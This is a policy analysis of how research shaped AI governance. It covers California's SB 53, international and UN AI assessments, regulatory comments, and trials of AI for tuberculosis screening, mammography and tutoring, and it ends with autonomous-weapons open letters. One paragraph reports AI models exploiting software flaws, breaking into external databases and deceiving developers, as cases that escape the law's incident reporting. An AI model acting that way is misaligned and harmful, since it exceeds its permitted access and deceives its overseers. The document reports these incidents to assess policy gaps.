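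*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) neither supported nor opposed any particular bill. It offered eight principles and an approach it called "trust but verify", in which government draws on companies' expertise, because they know most about their own models, but also has independent ways to check their claims. At the time, companies disclosed little that outsiders could check. In an index of 14 major developers, the average transparency score was 34% for training data, 31% for how they reduced risks, and 15% for what happened once people used their models.

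The group also had to decide what counts as evidence of harms that have not yet happened. Medicine can insist on randomised trials, but the science of testing AI models is too immature for that, so the group also accepted historical comparisons, simulations and tests in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. They argued that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They also cited the Stern Review, a study for the British government that used economic models to estimate the costs of climate change. It put the long-run cost of climate change at no less than 5% of GDP a year, compared with about 1% for reducing emissions. This broad standard admits some weak evidence, but a stricter one would have left the group with almost nothing to say about the worst risks.

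By mid-2025 Senator Scott Wiener had a new bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill would also require the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. The announcement credited the working group's recommendations, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) also described the bill as an attempt to implement them. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

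The enacted text, which the archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), follows the report closely enough that the two can be compared side by side. The last column lists what legislators removed during negotiations and what they never included.

| The working group's advice | What SB 53 does | Removed or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers disclose their safety and security practices | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summaries of their risk assessments with each new model | Public disclosure of risk assessments for models used only inside the company; anything on how developers obtain their training data |
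| Encourage independent evaluation, and protect outside testers from bans and lawsuits | Developers must describe how far they used outside evaluators | Compulsory independent audits from 2030; any legal protection for outside testers |
| Protect whistleblowers, and consider covering more than breaches of the law | Protects employees who work on critical safety risks and report a catastrophic danger, even a lawful one | Protection for contractors |
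| Collect incident reports, starting with a narrow definition; compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; members of the public may report | Some kinds of incident in which nobody has yet come to harm |
| Set thresholds that officials can update | Covers models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; a state department recommends changes every year | The Attorney General's power to change who is covered |

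The Act matches the working group's advice most closely on incident reporting. The group advised starting with a short list of reportable events, because other reporting systems had collected so many trivial reports that officials missed the important ones. It also advised requiring developers to report, letting users do so voluntarily, and allowing the agency that receives the reports to share them with other agencies that have relevant expertise. The Act does all of this. The combination is specific enough that the report is the more likely source, though a legislator could have thought of it independently.

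The legislature also drew on the report in the Act's opening findings. It praised the working group's "sound principles" in one finding and repeated those principles almost word for word in several others. The working group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key ways to make the industry more transparent. The corresponding finding in the Act includes whistleblower protections and public information sharing but leaves out third-party evaluations.

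That omission fits the rest of the bargaining. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed a dozen changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, including removing the audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Business groups such as the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, although the frontier AI developer Anthropic supported it. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), the journalist Jason Winshell attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In a later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), he reported that late amendments had also narrowed which workers the whistleblower rules protect. The working group had left open whether to cover contractors, noting that doing so would improve accountability but cost companies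 more.

The provisions that survived were mostly ones companies could easily accept. According to the Act's findings, the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily. The provisions that were removed mostly concerned checks by outsiders, so the law as passed relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do.

One piece of research entered the law as a concession to industry. Bommasani and colleagues had urged policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, and SB 53 accordingly excludes dangers from information a model gives out if people can find substantially the same information elsewhere. The committee listed this exemption among the changes that answered the bill's opponents. But the information has to be available from a source "other than a foundation model", the kind of general-purpose model the law covers, so developers cannot excuse a dangerous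 new model by pointing out that last year's model was nearly as dangerous. The clause sets the baseline at a world without these models, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of marginal risk as a concept.

The report is more likely to have influenced Newsom than Wiener, who had wanted compulsory safety protocols and audits before the working group existed. Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the next a year later. He had commissioned the report, so he could not easily reject a bill that drew on it. In his signing statement, which the Future of Privacy Forum quotes in *California's SB 53*, he hoped for "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", a phrase very close to one in the report. But the second bill was also much weaker than the first, and he might have signed it without any report. The report might also have led to nothing if the US Senate had not voted 99 to 1, just before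 Wiener's announcement, to drop a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Most likely, the researchers gave Wiener and Newsom, who had disagreed, something they could both work from, and supplied many of the details.

The approach has since spread. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois among the states with laws on frontier models that combine transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that California's law has already inspired similar frameworks in the other two states. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California report, so the study is an assessment of the approach by some of its designers. They still want more capacity for independent evaluation and better information about serious incidents.

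The second of these wishes shows what was lost in the bargaining. By November 2026, according to Ziosi, AI models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into external databases. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A database break-in that hurt no one would generally count only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. California officials may therefore never receive reports of the incidents that would be most useful for anticipating future risks.

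The clearest test will begin on 1 January 2027. From then on, the state must publish yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports, and the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions in light of new scientific literature. This comes close to committing the government to act on future findings. But the legislature can ignore the recommendations, and if it does so after a year with many incidents, it will be hard to keep calling the law a way of generating evidence for policy.

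### Assessments written for many governments

California could commission its own experts, but most governments cannot, and they have reason to share the work. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, world leaders asked for what became the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the team of more than 30 people who write it. Outside specialists read early drafts. Panels of government nominees and senior researchers then comment on a full draft, along with reviewers from civil society and from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers consider all the comments but don't have to accept any.

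This arrangement protects the text from government interference. Bengio and colleagues state that the government nominees gave only technical feedback. But because no government has to agree to the text, any government is free to ignore it. The second edition lists China, India and most of the larger European states among the countries that nominated panel members. It does not list the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

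The second edition also covers less ground than the first. It concentrates on risks from the most capable models and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition discussed. The narrower scope is meant to allow more depth where uncertainty is greatest and to complement the United Nations' own panel. An official who needs evidence about unfair hiring software or a data centre's power use will have to look elsewhere.

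The first edition has the best-documented influence so far. The California working group based its account of AI's abilities and risks directly on it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did the same in its analysis of SB 53, setting out the report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) and quoting its description of the evidence dilemma. The Act's findings mention catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but leave out systemic risks such as job losses or dependence on a few companies. The first edition had described the evidence for hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as growing but still unclear, and the evidence for scams, bias and breaches of privacy as well established. California's legislators therefore used the assessment, which deliberately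 makes no recommendations, to justify a law about the less certain group of risks, presumably because the possible damage was so much greater.

Much of this influence came through people who worked on more than one report. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the lead writers of the California report, were both in the writing group for the second edition of the international report. Stephen Clare, one of that edition's two lead writers, also helped write *Trust but Verify*. Sharing writers is an efficient way to move knowledge between institutions, and probably more reliable than sending a minister a long document. But when reports share writers, their agreement may reflect fewer independent judgements than the number of reports suggests.

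The United Nations has since created a second assessment body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections, from a list the Secretary-General drew up after an open call. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva, received it that month.

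Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned the panel's independence in July, as did the British outlet Byline Times in September. The UN's rules offer some protection, since members speak for themselves and must declare conflicts of interest. But declaring a conflict does not remove it, and the members got their seats through a vote of governments. A rule that protects the panel's independence from governments may also do little to protect its independence from companies, and vice versa.

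The IPCC, the climate panel that governments founded in 1988 and that inspired both bodies, handles the problem differently. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* describes its methods. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists chooses among them based on expertise, region, gender and discipline. These experts seek agreement through discussion rather than by voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard phrases tied to stated ranges of probability. Governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line and may edit it, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

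The IPCC's process is slow, with six full assessments in 37 years, and it lets diplomats influence the wording. But governments find it difficult to dispute a text they have approved, and once they have endorsed a summary, they are not supposed to reopen its content in the UN's climate negotiations. Neither AI body has anything comparable. Bengio's writers have more freedom than the IPCC's, and governments are correspondingly less committed to the result.

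The IPCC's method would probably not suit AI. An assessment that takes more than five years would describe models that nobody uses any more. Critics have also long complained that the IPCC's search for agreement leads it to concentrate on outcomes it can quantify and to play down extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about the extreme possibilities, so a panel that published only what everyone accepted might leave out what a government most needs to hear.

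Bommasani proposes using the NeurIPS conference to build scientific consensus on AI, by which he means general agreement among a field's experts, based on evidence they have accumulated over time. He argues that AI has many ways of producing evidence and at least one good way of synthesising it, but no way of reaching consensus. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024, and he thinks both researchers and officials would trust it. He suggests starting cheaply with a standing working group, a special track for papers that try to settle disputes, and debates with surveys of the audience before and after.

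He would begin with questions the law already depends on. One is which tests meet the "state of the art" standard in the EU's AI Act. Another is whether to use thresholds based on computing power. Some researchers think these thresholds are workable, some call them poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside other measures. An agreed answer to either question would be useful immediately.

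One objection is that this is not the conference's job, and that scientists who enter politics will suffer for it. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and has often widened its scope. He would also keep to questions that depend on expertise, such as which tests to trust, and avoid ideological ones, such as whether to regulate. Another objection is that the field is too divided, since some experts expect AI to replace all human labour within a few years and others regard it as an important but normal technology. Bommasani answers that climate scientists disagreed fiercely too, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on better ways to measure the present. He concedes that the AI industry pays for much of the conference and supplies many of its leaders and participants, but believes that rules on conflicts of interest could contain the problem.

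The second objection seems weaker than the first. Researchers can agree on how to test a model without agreeing on where the technology is heading, and even a short list of trusted tests would be useful to regulators. It is less clear that a conference with hardly any staff of its own could keep the list up to date, or that officials would treat its working group as speaking for the field.

### Comments on proposed rules

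US federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and consider them before issuing the final version. Researchers can comment without an invitation or a seat on a panel. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by four researchers at the University of Washington, is the most detailed study of the comments that researchers and others submit.

The team searched federal records for consultations that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. They found 40, from ten agencies, with 13,698 comments in total. They removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, as well as duplicates from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. A language model extracted every citation, and the team checked the results against a sample annotated by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal texts, government documents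 and websites, and compared the groups of commenters after adjusting for comment length.

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, with a plausible range from under five times to more than fourteen. University, government and civil society comments also contained more than twice as many citations of all kinds as business comments of the same length. Businesses mostly cited websites. The researchers had half expected companies to swamp regulators with technical material, a tactic known as information capture, but found little sign of it in these comments.

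The researchers note that businesses have far better access to policymakers through lobbying, testimony to Congress and the press, so companies may not need to cite research to have influence. They also see a contradiction between the industry's calls for evidence-based policy and how little evidence it submits. Many organisations of every kind cited their own work, but more than half of these self-citations came from 38 commenters, about a third of them civil society groups. Any narrowing of the evidence that regulators see may therefore come as much from a few organisations that often cite themselves as from industry as a whole.

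Using Roger Pielke's terms, the team treats civil society groups, which cited every kind of source, as honest brokers and businesses as issue advocates. The data are not enough to support this, because a campaigner can cite laws, articles and government reports in support of a single demand, and the study did not record what the commenters were asking for.

The study also found that 41.9% of the research citations were to preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review by other experts. Of these, 43.5% later appeared in a reviewed journal or conference, and some of the rest were probably too recent to have done so. Regulators need preprints to keep up with a fast-moving field, but using them means judging quality themselves, which they are often poorly equipped to do.

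Formal publication would not solve this. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, recall a 2010 article in a leading economics journal, which reported that growth falls sharply once a country's debt passes a certain level. European governments used it to justify spending cuts after the financial crisis. When other economists tried to reproduce the result, they found missing data, calculation errors, and no consistent link between debt and growth. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams fear that AI policy could also rely on flawed research, because publications in computing grew by 72% between 2019 and 2024 while conferences still rarely check results. They want researchers to register their predictions before running an experiment, use larger samples, and publish the experiments that fail.

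*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* summarises Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the passages where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially comments from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping the decision for themselves.

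This is the best available evidence that research is often cited without influencing the rule. But about a third of the citations did accompany a change, and an agency that considers an argument and rejects it for good reason has still used it. In a survey, former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Nobody has yet measured how research affects AI rules, and many of the consultations in the Washington study had not produced a rule by the time the team finished. Researchers could measure this by comparing proposed and final texts and checking whether particular changes follow particular studies. The comparison would be most revealing where the agency had first leaned against a study's conclusions.

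### Researchers inside government

The most direct route is for governments to employ the researchers, as Ed Felten advised. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. Its staff test frontier models, sometimes before release, for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Nine of them also form most of the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. Officials can ask the institute questions and get answers based on first-hand use of the models, which few outside academics can offer.

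However, the institute can test unreleased models only if companies agree to share them, and most of the leading companies are American. The US government blocked its early access to models until October 2026. During such a block, the institute can still test models, but only after the public has them, when a warning can no longer delay their release.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests models and helps to develop standards, also largely through agreements with developers. Neither body was set up as a regulator, and one lobbying group found that NIST did not want to enforce anything. An alarming test result leads to a restriction only if a company chooses to respond or a minister with legal powers decides to act.

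The EU has gone further by giving researchers a formal role in law. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union or meets the conditions for the Act's strictest duties. The Commission may then use its enforcement powers, but it doesn't have to. The alert still puts a dated warning from the Commission's own experts on record before the outcome is known, so a later inquiry could see what officials knew when they decided.

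## Can researchers identify the uses that deserve public support?

Governments fund AI as well as regulate it, and researchers often advise them on which uses to support. Such advice can contain three separate claims. The first is that a use is technically possible, for example that software can spot signs of tuberculosis on a chest X-ray. The second is that it helps people in practice, for example that clinics with the software find and cure more patients. The third is that it deserves public money more than the nurses or drugs the same money would buy.

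AI researchers are well placed to judge what is technically possible. They can't judge alone whether a tool helps, because that depends on what doctors, patients or teachers do with it. Measuring this takes people who know the field and how to run trials. Economists can estimate what each extra cure costs, but whether to pay for it is a political choice. Mistakes are likely when a researcher shows that something is possible and a minister treats this as a reason to buy it.

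### Drawing up the candidates

*Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti et al., 2019) offers a good model for proposing uses of AI. The 22 researchers consulted specialists in many fields and covered 13 areas, from electricity to finance. They marked a use "High Leverage" if specialists already saw the problem as a bottleneck and machine learning suited it. They marked it "Long-term" if it would matter mainly after 2040, and "Uncertain Impact" if it might not cut emissions at all.

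Forecasting for power grids was labeled "High Leverage." Supply on a grid must match demand at every moment, so operators keep coal and gas plants running on standby in case clouds cover the solar panels. Better forecasts would let them keep fewer of those plants running. The benefit of self-driving cars is uncertain, because each trip might use less fuel but people might make so many more trips that emissions rise.

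Rolnick and colleagues admit that the labels rest partly on their subjective judgement. They also left out every climate measure where machine learning does not apply. A minister can therefore use the list to choose among uses of machine learning, but not between a forecasting system and a new power line. They ask fairly little of governments, mainly that they consult machine learning experts when planning infrastructure and release useful data.

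*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), by Cuéllar, Jeff Dean of Google, the computer scientist David Patterson and six others, draws on interviews with two dozen experts. It proposes 18 milestones, each with a prize of at least $1 million. It wants wealthy technologists to fund the prizes, which largely avoids the question of public money. Sponsors had awarded 12 of the 18 earlier prizes it lists, in a median of three years.

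A prize works best when the milestone names a benefit that outsiders can check. For retraining, Cuéllar and colleagues suggest helping an American who earns $30,000 or less to learn, in three to six months, a skill that adds at least $15,000 to their yearly income. Their "teacher's aide" milestone is less precise, and could be measured by hours saved and teachers' satisfaction. They want randomised trials where the stakes are high, but think surveys and the market can more often be enough for tools aimed at teachers.

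That exception looks unwise. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a 2025 trial with 193 teachers at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania gave a random group of them an AI assistant for preparing lessons and exams. Students' average scores did not change, but their motivation fell slightly, and students of the weaker teachers did worse on standardised exams. A survey of how much time teachers saved would not have measured these effects on students.

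### Reading X-rays for tuberculosis

More than 10 million people develop tuberculosis each year, and national programmes miss an estimated three million of them. Chest X-rays reveal many cases in people who report no symptoms, but many of the countries with the most tuberculosis have few radiologists to read the images. Software that reads them appeared around 2010. It gives each X-ray a score, and anyone whose score is above a chosen threshold gets a laboratory test.

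The South African outlet Daily Maverick (2020) reported that in late 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) judged the software's accuracy "similar" to that of human readers. Since 2021 WHO has advised that programs "may be used in place of human readers" to screen people aged 15 and over. It made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. A WHO (2025) guideline keeps the recommendation.

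The 2021 advice rested on the diagnostic accuracy of three products. Accuracy shows that software can do the job of the person reading the X-rays, but it does not show that more people recover. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* expects fairer access to care if the software helps countries expand X-ray screening, and notes that the programs cannot detect other lung diseases.

Choosing the threshold takes more than an AI researcher's expertise. Suppose a program catches 90% of tuberculosis cases and wrongly flags 20% of people without the disease. Among 1,000 people with a cough at a clinic, 100 of whom have tuberculosis, it would send 270 for laboratory tests and find 90 patients, or one for every three tests. Among 1,000 villagers, 10 of whom have the disease, it would send 207 for tests and find nine, or one for every 23. A higher threshold would require fewer tests but miss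 more patients. Researchers can calculate this trade-off, but a health ministry has to decide how many tests it can afford. Scott (2025) found that the right threshold for screening whole communities was still unsettled.

Products also differ in how well they read X-rays. When 12 programs and two clinicians read the same X-rays, six of the programs matched the more experienced clinician. In June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), WHO moved from recommending this type of software to approving six products, so a ministry can now buy from a list checked by someone other than the seller.

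### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The evidence for AI in mammography is stronger. In Sweden two radiologists normally read every scan, and the MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need both. Researchers randomly divided 105,934 women in the national screening programme into two groups. In one, a commercial AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

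Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. False alarms did not increase. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear, epocrates reports.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because screening also detects slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore uses a more demanding main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. If the extra cancers found at screening were dangerous, fewer interval cancers should follow.

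In the final results, released in January 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). This difference, which headlines called a 12% reduction, could easily have arisen by chance, since it amounts to roughly 82 cancers against 93 in groups of about 53,000 women. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI support was no worse than double reading. That is still impressive because radiologists had so much less work to do.

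The Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the Swedish government paid for the trial, so the evidence for the software does not come only from its maker. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the researchers' view that the findings could justify using AI in screening programmes, particularly where staff are short. Each health authority still has to check how closely its programme resembles Sweden's. Most of the saving comes from dropping the second reading, so a country where one radiologist already reads each scan would save much less.

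### AI tutors

Expectations for AI in education went well beyond the evidence from trials. In June 2024 Sal Khan, founder of the online teaching non-profit Khan Academy, called AI tutoring the biggest positive transformation education had ever seen. By April 2026 he was saying that for many students it had been a non-event, according to *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?* (Cardoso-Silva, 2026).

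People had good reasons to be optimistic about AI tutoring at first. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that human tutoring raises test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, among the largest effects of anything schools do. A gain of that size moves a student from the 50th percentile to roughly the 60th. But the paper also notes that intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student a year, and an AI model can hold a similar conversation for almost nothing. At Harvard, physics students learned about twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a good class, although the researchers tested them immediately afterwards.

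Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary teaching, and their results point in different directions.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in junior secondary schools | Middle-school students behind in maths, in 18 schools | About 2,400 undergraduates, with 30 instructors |
| Where they met the tutor | In pairs, in lessons their teacher planned and led | Individually, during daily remedial sessions | As an optional assistant on the course website |
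| Comparison group | Usual maths lessons | Usual remedial teaching, often with other practice software | Usual teaching without the assistant |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Use | 69% reached the 12 hours requested | Typical student messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
| Measure | Maths test by an outside assessor | School district's maths test | Final course grades |
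| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in sections of the same course |

The Sierra Leone result is the most encouraging. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes lessons in which the teacher set the goals, students worked through the material with Google's model, and the class then discussed it. Teachers in the comparison group received the same training, so the training cannot explain the gain. But the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03, which is almost nothing, to 0.49. Students who started stronger in maths also gained more, so the tutor may widen the gap between students.

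In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low studied Khan Academy's practice exercises together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and withholds answers. Students gained about as much as earlier research would predict from the exercises alone. Almost every student tried the tutor once, but in the second year the typical student messaged it in only 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on suggested prompts.

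The Maryland result is harder to interpret. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) found that grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access to the assistant than in sections of the same course without it. Playtech's *AI la facultate* puts the difference at 4.12 points out of 100. Across all the courses, the fall was 2.88 points, which was not statistically significant. If the tool had caused the whole 4.12-point fall, and only among the 15% of students who opened it, those students would have lost about 28 points each, which is hard to believe. The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggests in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) that offering the assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable and so led students to use other chatbots. Differences between instructors may also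 have contributed, since there were only 30 of them.

The trials tested different products on different students, so nobody can rank the tutors from them. But the largest gain came where teachers built the tutor into lessons, and students mostly ignored it where using it was up to them. Other experiments also suggest that the way a tutor is built into teaching matters. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials in American elementary schools, where nearly half the children left to use an AI reading platform on their own never used it, even though they had dedicated time for it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found the most encouraging results when AI help was part of a routine that required students to master each exercise. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026)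 reports gains from tools that instructors designed for their own courses.

An AI researcher testing Khanmigo in a laboratory would have learned whether its hints were correct and clear, but hints matter little if students don't ask for them. Teachers might have predicted this problem, and Khan had told Cuéllar and colleagues that perhaps only 15% of homes would welcome the world's best human tutors, even for free.

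### Enthusiasts, sellers and the wrong bottleneck

People overrate what they have built, which is one reason to distrust researchers' recommendations. Even when a trial is sound, this bias can affect which figures they emphasise. Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the Tennessee trial, but when its founder, Khan, publicised the results in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he chose to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14, the estimate for students who took part actively for a full year. Google Cloud likewise advertises a rise to the 64th percentile, which applies to students who completed 12 hours, instead of the 60th for everyone in the classes that got the tutor. A school system pays for all its students, including those who barely use the tool, so it should plan on the lower figures.

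A related worry is that developers test their own products, and company funding of AI research raises the same worry well beyond education. In Sierra Leone, Google sensibly hired Oxford MeasurEd to write and score the tests without knowing which students had used the tutor, and published the analysis plan in advance. But Google still helped to design the trial and analyse the results. Developers do sometimes report unfavourable results about their own products. University of Maryland staff reported that an assistant the university had built seemed to do harm.

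Some problems have a bottleneck that AI does not address. Software can read an X-ray, but a clinic without laboratory tests or drugs cannot treat the patient. Rolnick and colleagues similarly acknowledge that technologies to address climate change have existed for years without society adopting them at scale. Screening for tuberculosis and breast cancer suited AI because reading images was a large part of the work and trained readers were scarce. For students behind in maths, attention and encouragement seem to have been scarce.

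A tool with modest benefits can still be worth funding if it is cheap. The Tennessee programme cost about $15 per student a year and produced roughly a quarter of the gain from human tutoring for less than a hundredth of its usual price, so it may well deserve public money. But the exercises would probably have produced similar gains without the chatbot, so the evidence supports paying for supervised practice more than for AI.

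The uses that deserve public support can also vary by country. Cuéllar and colleagues report 3.6 doctors per 1,000 people in the United States and 0.5 in Honduras, so a tool that lets nurses do more could be far more valuable in Honduras, if clinics there have the equipment to use it. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, whose members come from many countries, is better placed to compare such cases than researchers in a few rich countries.

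### What would settle a claim of benefit

The best evidence would be a randomised trial run by people with no stake in the result, who choose in advance which outcome to measure. Otherwise, a trial of an AI tutor could measure test scores, grades, attendance, confidence and many other things, and one of them would probably improve by luck. Economists record their plans in a public database, the AEA RCT Registry, so readers can check whether the reported outcome was the planned one. The outcome should also be something people value, such as fewer missed cancers or better marks in an exam taken without AI. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in an exam without it.

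The choice of comparison matters just as much. Testing an AI tutor against ordinary lessons shows whether the whole program helps. To find out whether the AI itself helps, a study needs a third group that gets the same exercises, teachers and time without the chatbot. Officials should insist on this third group before paying extra for the AI.

AI researchers may object that trials are too slow to keep up with new models. Google's model changed during the eight weeks in Sierra Leone, and the Maryland assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already old when the results appeared. The objection is partly valid for tools whose weakness is accuracy, but weaker for tutors that students ignore, since a better model alone doesn't make students ask it questions. WHO's approach to tuberculosis software offers a partial solution. One thorough assessment supports a recommendation for a type of tool, and quicker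 checks decide which new products qualify.

Governments can also wait for evidence before funding a use of AI. The University of Maryland considered giving the assistant to every instructor, but ran the trial first. It then sent the results, along with guidance on using AI in teaching, to the instructors in the 40 courses that have such tools.

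## Did warnings about autonomous weapons produce rules?

Researchers who warn about a weapon want governments to act before there is harm to measure, and nobody can run a trial of an arms race. Their longest-running warning is about autonomous weapons, which AI researchers have campaigned against in large numbers since 2015. By December 2026, states had not agreed on any binding international rules written for these weapons, though the ordinary laws of war apply to them.

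### Three letters

On 28 July 2015, AI and robotics researchers released the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* at one of their field's main conferences. The letter concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. These would include armed quadcopters that search for people fitting a description, but not cruise missiles or drones whose targets a person has chosen.

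The signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years, not decades, and argued that a global arms race would be almost inevitable if one major military power pressed ahead. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare or costly materials, so the signatories expected every significant military power to be able to mass-produce them, making them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They predicted that the weapons would reach the black market and then terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them for assassinations or to kill members of one ethnic group. The signatories therefore wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

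The signatories conceded that replacing soldiers with machines would save lives on the owner's side, but argued that it would make going to war easier. They also compared themselves to chemists, most of whom want nothing to do with chemical weapons, and feared that AI weapons would turn the public against their whole field.

These weapons are dangerous because they are cheap, but their low price also makes a ban hard to enforce, which weakens the letter's case. The letter implies a partial answer, that black markets get their weapons from what armies have mass-produced, so a ban that bound the major powers would shrink the supply. That argument is good for rifles but weaker for drones, because anyone can buy the parts and copy the software.

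Stop Killer Robots (2015), an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reported that 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people had signed an open letter on autonomous weapons. The signatories included Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

In August 2017, heads of AI and robotics companies signed *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Future of Life Institute, 2017). Morris (2017) reported 116 signatories. The letter, addressed to the convention's member states, welcomed a new group of government experts on autonomous weapons and offered it technical advice. The group was due to meet for the first time the day after the letter's release, but the UN had cancelled the meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions. Morris noted that the press release demanded a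 ban but the letter did not. The Future of Life Institute called the letter the first joint position by companies in the field.

In 2018 the campaign turned to researchers' own conduct. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals signed at the outset, according to *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). The pledge did not cover drones under human control or systems that only shoot down other weapons.

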